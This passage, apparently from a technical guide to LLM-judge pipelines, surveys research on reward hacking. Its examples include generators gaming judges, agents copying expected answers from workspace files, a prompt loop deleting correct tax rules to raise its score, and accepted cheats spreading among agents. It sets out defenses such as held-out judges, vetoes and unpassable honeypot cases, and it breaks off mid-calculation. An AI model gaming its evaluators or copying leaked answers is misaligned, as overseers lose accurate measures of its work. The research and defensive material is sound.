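Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that needs no labels. The builder asks each judge separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "this chapter contradicts the canon" and "this chapter is consistent with the canon". If both judges accept both statements, they share an error. The test exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after correction for a tendency to say yes. It misses cases where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one.

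When the draft is a program, running it gives the judge evidence that doesn't come from reading the code. Two models might both read the code for a record button and believe it works, but a silent recording would show that both are wrong. The judge's errors are still not fully independent of the generator's if a language model decides which features to try, as in Anthropic's harness.

Mechanical checks depend even less on a model's reading. A lookup that checks Tam's eye colour against the facts file is not affected by how well the sentence is written. This advantage shrinks if the generator also writes the checks, because it can build the same misunderstanding of a requirement into both the program and its tests. Even a fairly weak check may be more useful than a second judge if it makes mistakes on different drafts from the first judge.

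People are the remaining source, and their errors also overlap. Kohli sampled ten human labels for each item and estimated that a panel of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as his nine models. Adding a tenth model to his MNLI panel would raise its effective votes only from 2.18 to 2.21. Adding a person who is as accurate as the models but whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise them to 3.18, provided that the pipeline gives the person's verdict enough weight. If it counts as one vote in ten, the models will outvote it. People can't vote on every draft in an unattended pipeline, but they can score a sample beforehand, which the builder also needs to measure the judges' correlations.

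## How optimising for a judge's score goes wrong, and how to detect it

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary drafts may agree with them much less on drafts that a pipeline has revised to raise the judge's score, because the pipeline tends to keep drafts that the judge overrates.

### When a rising score is gaming

Let *s* be the judge's score for a draft and *q* the draft's quality on the same scale. Write E[*s*ₜ] and E[*q*ₜ] for their averages over all the drafts that the pipeline might produce in round *t*. Gaming occurs between two rounds if

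E[*s*ₜ₊₁] > E[*s*ₜ] while E[*q*ₜ₊₁] ≤ E[*q*ₜ]

The definition uses averages because a single lucky verdict can raise the score of a draft that hasn't changed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats falling quality as the characteristic sign of the problem, but notes that an exploit can also raise the score while quality stays the same. Applying the definition requires measuring *q* separately, such as with human ratings.

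Not every error in a judge leads to gaming. A constant bias is harmless here, since it leaves the order of the drafts unchanged. But suppose the error depends on some feature *x* of the draft, such as the number of similes, so that *s* = *q* + *bx*. A revision then changes the score by

Δ*s* = Δ*q* + *b*Δ*x*

If the judge overvalues each simile by 0.2 points, a revision that adds five similes and lowers the quality by 0.5 will raise the score by 0.5. The loop will keep that revision and similar ones in later rounds. Scoring the draft again would reveal random error, but it won't reveal this error because the judge repeats it every time.

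A judge can have such an error and still do well on an ordinary test. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, which here stand for five kinds of draft.

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On random drafts, the judge's average error is only 0.05. A test on 30 drafts would probably include one of kind D and none of kind E. But if the pipeline generates *n* drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it keeps one of kind *i* is *F*ᵢⁿ − *F*ᵢ₋₁ⁿ, where *F*ᵢ is the share of drafts that score no higher than kind *i*. This gives the following averages.

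| Drafts generated | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At first, selection picks good drafts of kind C, but as the number of candidates grows, it increasingly picks the rare drafts that the judge overrates. Quality can also fall from the start. In another version of the example, the judge gives 0.90 to the worthless drafts of kind A, which are the most common, and choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts lowers the expected quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

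### An experiment with essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first controlled demonstration of this divergence in which the judge and human raters applied the same rubric. The experiment started from 23 college application essays written by people and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A single model acted as both judge and author. It scored the essay from 1 to 10, suggested improvements and then rewrote it, five times per run. Three people scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

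The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human raters did. Human scores fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. The rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style, and both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. On the other criteria, human scores stopped improving after one rewrite or fell in the last few rewrites.

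The conversation history seems to have caused much of the divergence. When Pan and colleagues gave the same model each essay separately, without the earlier feedback and drafts, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap was clear when author and judge both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. They think a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays in each condition, though, the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

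The divergence was also smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although comparing two models from the same company can't establish a trend.

### What happens with newer models

Later experiments have found inflated scores even when the judge starts each review in a new conversation. The two most relevant of these experiments replace human raters with a standard that the loop cannot change.

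In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a loop that rewrote research papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. The loop could not alter the experiments, figures, equations or results. In at most eight rounds, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10. The gain was 1.47 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini.

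Some of this gain may be deserved, since a clearer paper is easier to follow. But changing how a paper presented its importance raised scores more than polishing its sentences did. In one case, the reviewer dropped three of its six criticisms and softened the other three, although the revision had resolved none of them. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

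Unlike most pipelines, the loop was designed to manipulate the reviewer. A revision agent without that aim still raised Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.55 points on a smaller set of papers, compared with 1.02 for the adversarial loop. A generator may therefore drift towards what the judge scores highly even if nobody tells it to.

The reviewer became more favourable about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds, but more severe in its criticisms in 31.6%. Among the rounds in which the overall score rose, the reviewer's criticisms became more severe in 15.8%. A pipeline can therefore log the judge's list of faults separately from its score, and flag the draft for inspection when the score rises but the faults get worse.

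In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learn from those judgements. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed. This training changed the model's weights, which a revision pipeline does not do. However, a gap similar to the one produced by training on the judge's scores also appeared without training, when the model chose, from several attempts, the answer the judge preferred.

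Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. After the training, a Gemma judge accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55%. The training had therefore produced mistakes that convinced language models in general, not only the judge used in training.

The size of the gap depends on how often the generator is right. If a share *a* of its answers is correct, the acceptance rate *p* is

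*p* = *a* × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the gap *p* − *a* cannot exceed 1 − *a*. To keep the model's accuracy low, Zhou had prevented it from reasoning step by step. In a test where it could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. A pipeline is therefore most at risk of a large gap on work that its generator usually gets wrong.

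Changing the judge's procedure helped more than adding judges. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while checking the candidate, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, it accepted 1.2% of them. A chapter has no single right answer, but the same method could work for checking continuity. A judge could first work out from the canon what a detective should know by chapter 12, and only then read the chapter to see whether the detective's knowledge matches.

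### Gaming in a working pipeline

One example from real use comes from Wahi's loop for rewriting prompts. The system had to explain what was wrong with a contract clause, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that used certain standard terms. Through trial and error, the loop produced a prompt that added stock wording full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying problems did not improve.

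Agents in early tests passed by copying the expected answers, which they found in workspace files containing the results of earlier evaluations. On a set of 47 contract cases, these agents scored 100%. The same system scored 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. Agents with access to the answers scored 100% on all six sets of cases, while agents without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

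Even a loop that finds no trick can go wrong if its measurement is faulty. In one case, an import script turned human reviewers' comments into labels for the test cases. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the script labelled the clause as acceptable whatever the reviewer had written, so a contract without required tax clauses counted as compliant. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a false alarm, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise the score. A wrong label that would make a one-off evaluation's score slightly inaccurate can cause a loop to remove a correct rule from every future run.

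The empty rubric beat a working one for a similar reason, since no model had looked for a weakness in the scoring script. Nothing in the pipeline flagged the mistake, and a person found it only by checking the result.

Wahi collected these cases while developing the system, not in a systematic search, and all the models came from one family. The cases therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often.

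### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

Some pipelines also have a model write the rubric, which can introduce errors before any judging begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics by eleven models on 150 tasks. Each task asked for a conclusion that the few documents supplied did not support, so an honest answer had to point this out. After one of the eleven models wrote a rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer intended to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer alongside an honest one. A rubric counted as exploited if Opus's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a verifier found that Opus's answer broke the task's written rules.

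One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. One rubric criterion gave full marks for "0.0%", treating the lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The answer written to please the judge scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

The share of rubrics that were exploitable ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures come from deliberate attacks by a strong model that could read the rubric, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary generator would find the same weaknesses. They also depend heavily on the verifier. On 45 difficult tasks, Qin and colleagues changed only the verifier and kept the rubrics, answers and judge's scores the same. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A builder who uses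 a model to measure gaming should therefore keep the same verifier throughout and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

The rubrics caused much of the problem. On the same 45 tasks, rubrics based directly on the written rules were never exploitable in the test. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. It lowered the rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the smaller improvements for two other models could have been chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, 27 of the 45 tasks had both exploitable and non-exploitable rubrics. A builder can reduce this risk by having people approve one rubric and reusing it, instead of generating a new one for every draft.

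Agreement among judges is little help in finding a weak rubric, because a rubric's wording can mislead them all in the same way. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of rubrics, and the one with the highest agreement between judges was not the hardest to exploit. Roy and colleagues then used successful attacks to revise their rubrics, stating what not to reward and capping the score when certain faults were present. These revisions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by about a fifth, from 46.4% to 36.0%, but hardly changed agreement between judges.

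### Which weaknesses a generator finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a generator never exploits, because it never produces the kind of text that would reveal them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined both factors in a measure called exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of responses per training step, *p* is the share of the generator's responses that contain a pattern, and *f* is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. If *N* is 256, a pattern that appears in 0.1% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.23. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.07, so the generator is likely to learn the second pattern first.

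Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, so testing the judge alone would have predicted the wrong first exploit in the other six. Exposure predicted only the first exploit, since in some runs another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later took over.

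Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on problems it could solve five to seven times in eight. On the hard problems, an accepted trick was often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so it had a large effect on training. Zhou's result is consistent with this, since the gap was largest when accuracy was low.

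The experiment was artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce the patterns, which it almost never did naturally. Runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Unlike the experiment, a revision pipeline has no training step, but its builder can make the same two measurements: how often a habit appears in the generator's drafts, and how much the judge's score rises when someone adds that habit to an otherwise unchanged draft. The generator's overused phrases are good candidates because they already appear often.

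When a pipeline revises its own instructions, a person can sometimes find the exploit by reading the revised instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied GEPA, which uses one model to improve another model's prompt. They gave it three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules. One rule rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users. The prompts that caused frequent gaming usually described the strategy in plain language. A model checking for signs of gaming found them more reliably in these prompts than in the written reasoning of models trained on the same scores.

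Biddulph and Carroll then had a model delete the offending instructions. The measured score fell, but the score for what they wanted rose. The conditions favoured this result, because most runs explicitly instructed the optimiser to look for exploits, and the model that edited the prompts was told which one to remove. Reading any text that the pipeline reuses, such as a style guide or a revision brief, is still an easy check. It doesn't guarantee safety, because a short, harmless-looking instruction can have large effects on the output.

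### How accepted cheating spreads

A pipeline often shows its agents earlier work, so one accepted cheat can influence what they do next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this effect with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, and only code that broke the rules could pass it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

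When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted or rejected, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

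Agents may learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is permitted and how to do it. Permission alone had an effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team condition without that statement. But the agents who copied rejected cheats had no such permission, and may have copied them because the cheats contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

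These results suggest removing a gamed draft from the generator's context instead of leaving it there with a note that the judge rejected it. Starting a new conversation also helps. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

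Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the agents could not pass all the tests honestly in any task. Cheating rates would probably be lower in a pipeline where honest work can succeed. Nobody has measured whether the effect occurs in fiction, but a generator that uses accepted chapters as examples could plausibly copy the features that misled the judge.

### A judge outside the loop

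A builder can detect gaming by scoring each version with a second, held-out judge whose scores and comments never reach the generator. The pipeline records how much each judge's score has changed since the original draft. If the score from the judge guiding the generator keeps rising while the held-out judge's score stays flat or falls, the builder should compare the versions.

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this check on a system that revises research papers by changing code, running experiments and rewriting the text. An AI reviewer guided most of the revisions, and a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, scored the results without influencing them. Across 30 papers, the guiding reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53, while Stanford Reviewer's rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15.

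Vats and colleagues conclude that the improvements are genuine. The held-out scores support some improvement, and the system added experiments that reviewers had asked for, so better presentation can't explain all of it. But the held-out gain was only 56% as large as the gain from the reviewer the system optimised for. The difference could come from gaming, or the two reviewers might use the scale differently. Both averages also use each paper's best revision instead of its last, which probably makes the gains look larger. A builder can compare the gains more fairly by dividing each one by how much that reviewer's scores normally vary between drafts.

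A held-out judge will miss any weakness that it shares with the guiding judge. In Zhou's experiment, scores from a Gemma judge outside the loop would have suggested progress, because it also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A held-out judge from another model family, with a differently worded rubric, is more likely to detect a trick that works on only one judge. If the pipeline uses the held-out judge's score to choose a version or decide when to stop, the loop starts optimising for that score too.

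### A frozen set of cases

A held-out set contains cases that the loop never uses to make or choose a change. Wahi split each set of test cases that was large enough into training and held-out cases at the start, and kept the split fixed. The models that diagnosed failures and wrote new instructions saw only the training cases. After each round, the program reported the pass rate on the held-out cases but not which ones had failed, because the loop could have used those details to fit the held-out cases.

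The warning sign is a pass rate that rises on the training cases but not on the held-out cases. In one run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the new instructions also worked on cases they weren't based on. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi used no held-out set when there were fewer than 20 cases.

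Held-out cases can reveal that a prompt has memorised particular examples, but they can't expose the judge's biases, because the same judge scores them. The stock vocabulary would have raised the pass rate on new contracts too, because the judge favoured it everywhere. Held-out cases also miss labelling errors that affect both parts of the set. A builder who keeps changing the pipeline in response to the held-out score gradually fits the pipeline to those cases, so a final test needs cases that nobody has used before.

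The builder of a pipeline that writes a single novel can reserve story premises instead of contracts, tune the prompts on the other premises, and then see whether the changes also improve books written from the reserved ones.

### Cases that no honest answer can pass

A perfect score can be a sign of cheating if the test includes a case that no honest answer can pass. Wahi discovered this by accident, because one of the 47 contract cases had a faulty expected answer that treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No sensible analysis would reach that conclusion, but the agents with access to the stored answers gave it anyway, which showed that they were copying.

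Wahi then began adding such cases deliberately. A pass triggers an investigation before the pipeline uses any result from that run. These cases should look like the others, and their results should not count towards the quality score, because passing more of them means the system is getting worse. A pass does not prove cheating, since it can also come from a bug or a coincidence.

For fiction, a builder could keep the judge's checklist hidden from the generator and include a question about an event that isn't in the story. If the judge marks the event as present, it isn't checking the story reliably. If the event starts appearing in new drafts, the checklist has probably leaked to the generator.

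These cases are good at detecting leaked answers, even when nobody knows how the leak occurred. They would not have caught the stock vocabulary, the deleted tax rules or a generator that writes in a style the judge overrates. A system that cheats only on some cases can also escape detection by not cheating on these.

### Regular human reading

People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, as with the empty rubric. They should read a sample of drafts at regular intervals, including some with high or fast-rising scores, where gaming is most likely. Reading only the drafts the judge rejects would miss gaming that succeeds.

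Readers should compare the versions blind, as in the essay experiment, without knowing which is newer or how the judge scored each one. Suppose they compare the first and last versions of 20 chapters and prefer the first in 15. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. If the judge's scores rose for most of those chapters, the builder has good evidence of gaming.

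A sample of 20 can reveal a large decline but will often miss a small one. Readers also disagree about quality, and like judges, they can be misled by polished prose and can miss problems that span chapters if they see only one chapter at a time. At least some readers of a long book therefore need to read several consecutive chapters, which takes much longer. An unattended pipeline can't wait for readers after every revision, so its builder has to do most of this reading in trial runs and repeat it after changing the generator, the judge or the rubric.

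## Combining mechanical checks with the judge's verdict

A pipeline that uses both mechanical checks and a judge has to combine their results into a single decision about each draft. The rule for combining them determines which faults the generator has to repair and which it can offset with good work elsewhere.

### Four rules applied to one chapter

In an invented example, a mechanical scan of a chapter from a historical novel produces three hits, two for overused phrases and one for a date. The chapter puts a harbour fire in 1873, but the facts file gives 1871. The judge, which does not have the facts file, scores the chapter 7.2 out of 10, above the pass mark of 6.0 that autonovel also uses for chapters.

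The simplest rule subtracts a penalty *c* for each of the *h* hits from the judge's score *s*:

*s* − *ch*

With a penalty of 0.3, the chapter scores 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 and passes. A high score from the judge can offset hits, so a chapter that the judge scores at 9.0 could contain ten wrong dates and still pass. A clean scan adds no points, so a dull chapter with no hits still needs a 6.0 from the judge.

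The penalty can depend on the kind of hit. *Slop Guard* (2026), a program that scans prose for signs of AI writing, multiplies the penalty for certain constructions by 1 + 2.5(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of hits of that kind. The multiplier is 1 for one hit, 3.5 for two and 6 for three. Three uses of one construction receive a larger penalty than one use each of three constructions, because repetition suggests a habit. Penalizing repetition more heavily makes sense for phrases, but one wrong date can matter more than several clichés.

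A weighted sum turns the scan result into a score of its own and averages it with the judge's. Suppose the scan score is 10 − 2*h*, with a minimum of zero, and has a weight of 0.3. The chapter then scores

0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.24

and passes. Here the generator can trade in both directions. A chapter with no hits receives 3 points from the scan alone, so it needs only 4.3 from the judge, and the generator can get weak chapters accepted by avoiding the listed phrases. And because the scan score can't fall below zero, a chapter with 8.6 from the judge passes however many hits it has. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a way to prevent the first problem when training image generators. A detected exploit cancels a positive score, but avoiding the exploit earns nothing, so the check doesn't become another target to optimise.

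A veto runs the checks first and rejects any draft that fails one. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models with rubrics, expresses a veto as a product:

*s* × *v*₁ × *v*₂ × …

where each *v* is 1 if the draft satisfies a hard constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Few builders would discard a chapter over two clichés, so suppose that only the wrong date triggers the veto. The pipeline then rejects the chapter without calling the judge, and no amount of good prose can compensate. The generator can still trade between faults that the veto doesn't cover. It is better to record that a vetoed draft has no score than to record a zero, which would distort any average. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating advice from language models in industry, follows this practice.

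A cap limits the judge's score after something has confirmed the defect. If the cap for a contradiction is 5.0, the chapter's score becomes

min(7.2, 5.0) = 5.0

and it fails. A second check, a person, or a judge with one narrow question can provide the confirmation. Here the question is whether the narrator gives the wrong year or a character misremembers it. If a character misremembers it on purpose for the plot, the cap doesn't apply.

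| Rule | If the date is a mistake | If a character misremembers the date |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.3 per hit | 6.3, accepted | 6.3, accepted |
| Weighted sum | 6.2, accepted | 6.2, accepted |
| Veto | no score, rejected | no score, rejected |
| Cap at 5.0 | 5.0, rejected | 7.2, accepted |

Only the cap gives the right decision in both cases, and only if the confirmation is correct. The cap also requires the judge's full review and usually another call. If a language model does the confirming, the generator can benefit from making a mistake look deliberate.

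These rules overlap. A penalty of more than 4 points for a contradiction works as a veto, since even a perfect 10 would then fall below 6.0. A pipeline can also combine them, with small penalties for clichés, a cap for possible contradictions, and a veto for an empty or truncated file.

### What a generator gains from a weighted sum

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of a judge's yes/no verdicts as the reward. The model's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

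The researchers also edited answers to 300 clinical cases before any training. Naming another specific item without analysing it raised the weighted score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A generator could therefore omit the most important recommendation, name an extra item without analysing it, and still get a higher score.

Grouping the same criteria, and crediting a group only when the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers' final method also gave each group a failure clause that cancelled its credit for a fault such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, and credit for one group could still offset failure in another. A language model, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria. The experiment also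 combined a judge's own criteria and changed the model's weights, which a revision pipeline does not do. But trades between criteria come from summing the scores, and any loop that keeps the higher-scoring draft rewards them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets it to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Extra merits therefore affect the score only when the answer is adequate.

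In another design, the mechanical check sets a range of scores, and the judge can only move the score within that range. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied this to mathematics, using a rule-based answer checker and a model trained to score solutions. On problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with only the checker and 54.6 with only the scoring model. Simply blending the two signals tended to make training unstable.

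For fiction, a pipeline could score chapters from 0 to 5 if they contain a contradiction and from 5 to 10 otherwise. Unlike a veto, this still ranks the failing chapters, which helps when no draft has passed yet and the pipeline has to choose one to revise. However, it requires a judge call for every failing draft.

### Wahi's case for a veto

Wahi's prompt-rewriting loop relies on a veto and on giving its components different powers. Only the Orchestrator has tools. It runs the test cases, reads and writes files, and applies changes. The Critic explains failures, the Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and the Teacher, which is the judge, grades that draft. These three components work only with text that the Orchestrator sends them, so they cannot apply changes or search for stored answers.

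A proposed change *p* has to get through three gates. The first consists of four mechanical checks. They limit the change to one new example and two edits (five if the Critic has called for restructuring), search for instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the changed prompt still parses and specifies the same output. The Teacher then looks for problems that no pattern can detect, such as a rule that merely memorises one test case. Let *M*(*p*) be 1 if the change passes all the checks, and *T*(*p*) be 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies the change only if

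*M*(*p*) × *T*(*p*) = 1

It then runs the training cases again. If *R* is the pass rate, it keeps the change only if

*R*(after) ≥ *R*(before)

A mechanical rejection therefore stands even if the Teacher approves the change, and the Teacher can also reject changes that pass the mechanical checks. The Teacher's opinion never counts as evidence that a change works, because only the measurement after the change can show that.

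The argument for this order is that a generator can learn to write what a judge likes, but persuasive wording doesn't affect a count of examples. In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) tested this with a loop that rewrote instructions for condensing text. They planted changes designed to impress a grader without helping much, such as by flattering it or repeating its vocabulary. Over three runs, a 32-billion-parameter judge kept 8 of the 11 planted changes and never selected the one real improvement. A mechanical gate, which checked whether the condensed text still contained the required items, kept none of the 11 and selected the real improvement every time.

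This comparison favours the mechanical gate because the same kind of measurement defined improvement. The judge was also a small model by current standards. The experiment shows that a good mechanical measure is hard to game, but no list of required items captures a novel's quality.

Wahi's log of 13 rejections and reversions, from about fifty iterations, breaks down as follows.

| Reason | Count |
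|---|---|
| The measured pass rate fell | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The system passed a case that no honest answer can pass | 1 |

The six changes that lowered the pass rate had all passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them. One of them cut the pass rate on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. Evidently, a judge can't reliably predict what a proposed change will do from reading it.

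The log contains less evidence for the checks that run before the judge. Wahi acknowledges that both rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions did not match the checks. The placeholder came from the early prototype, and a person caught it after the pipeline had accepted it. The checks before the judge therefore clearly succeeded in three cases, all instructions to read files or run commands, while measurement after the change stopped twice as many.

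The measurement also depends partly on a judge, because in several of the test sets a language model decides whether an explanation or a piece of free-form output passes. The prompt that added stock vocabulary could therefore raise the pass rate without making the system more accurate.

### The cost of each gate

Of the gates in Wahi's loop, the mechanical checks use almost no compute, a review by the Teacher takes around ten thousand tokens, and running the test cases takes tens of millions. In one run with 100 cases, the entire exchange between the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million and took up most of a 14-minute cycle. No gate rejected anything in that run, which Wahi describes as ordinary.

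Running the cheapest gates first keeps costs lowest. If a free check rejects 20% of drafts, running it first saves a fifth of the judge's calls. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the order of the gates doesn't affect the final decision as long as no gate alters what it examines, and that adding a gate never makes the combined decision more permissive. In a revision loop, however, the generator rewrites the draft after a rejection, so the order determines which fault it works on first.

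*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) also puts mechanical checks before a judge, in an agent that answers questions by looking up facts in several steps. The checks produced eight of the nine observed corrections. This was a pilot with a small model and five questions, and the configurations with checks also had other loop controls, such as limits on repeated actions. The result suggests that mechanical checks are worth trying first, but it doesn't show how much a judge would add on a harder task.

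### Where a veto goes wrong

When a mechanical check can veto an output, the judge cannot overturn the check's mistaken rejections. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models. In one audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of the errors came from differences in language, format or notation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

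Whether a check is more likely to accept bad output or reject good output depends on what it tests. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, unit tests accepted wrong programs more often than they rejected correct ones. Tests written by language models are especially risky. In one study, 61.9% of such tests for program repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers as the models they check get stronger. It recommends using these checkers alone where they accept most correct answers and few wrong ones, and combining them with a model elsewhere. A builder should therefore reserve vetoes for checks that have rejected very few good drafts in testing. A syntax error in a program justifies a veto, but a phrase on a list of discouraged phrases is usually better handled with a penalty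 or a note to the generator.

A veto also catches only what its author thought of. Wahi's scan for instructions to read files searches for known phrasings, so it misses an instruction that has the same effect but unexpected wording. In fiction, the date lookup would miss "two years after the old king died", even if the facts file shows that this was also 1873.

Rules can also contradict the instructions that the generator follows. The guidelines for Wahi's Optimizer allowed up to four edits and three examples, while the mechanical checks normally allowed two edits and one example, so the Optimizer could follow its instructions and still fail. In that loop, such a mistake only causes a retry, but another pipeline could waste many drafts before anyone noticed. A program can avoid this by building both the instructions and the checks from limits stored in one settings file.

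Anthropic's application-building harness gives the judge much more authority. The judge tests the running program, and the whole sprint fails if any criterion falls below its threshold. This works like a veto, except that the judge decides whether the draft has failed. A judge used this way can find faults that nobody listed, such as an on-screen control that does nothing. It can also find a real fault and excuse it, as Anthropic's early judges did.

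The two designs suit different kinds of evidence. Wahi's Teacher only reads a proposed change, so there is good reason to distrust its prediction. Anthropic's judge observes the running program, so its evidence is closer to Wahi's measurement after the change. Neither source compares the two designs on the same task. Someone building an application can use both, rejecting any output that fails a parser or reliable tests and using a judge with tools to assess what those checks miss. A chapter can't be run, so the judge of a novel has no comparable evidence, and checks against the facts file are the closest substitute.

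### The arithmetic of two gates

Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad drafts, and the builder wants to add a second gate. A draft must pass both gates to be accepted. If the second gate is another judge that also passes 30% of bad drafts, and the correlation between their errors is 0.39, the share of bad drafts that pass both is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.39 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.172

or about 17%. If the second gate is a mechanical check that catches only half of the bad drafts, but whose errors are independent of the judge's, the share is

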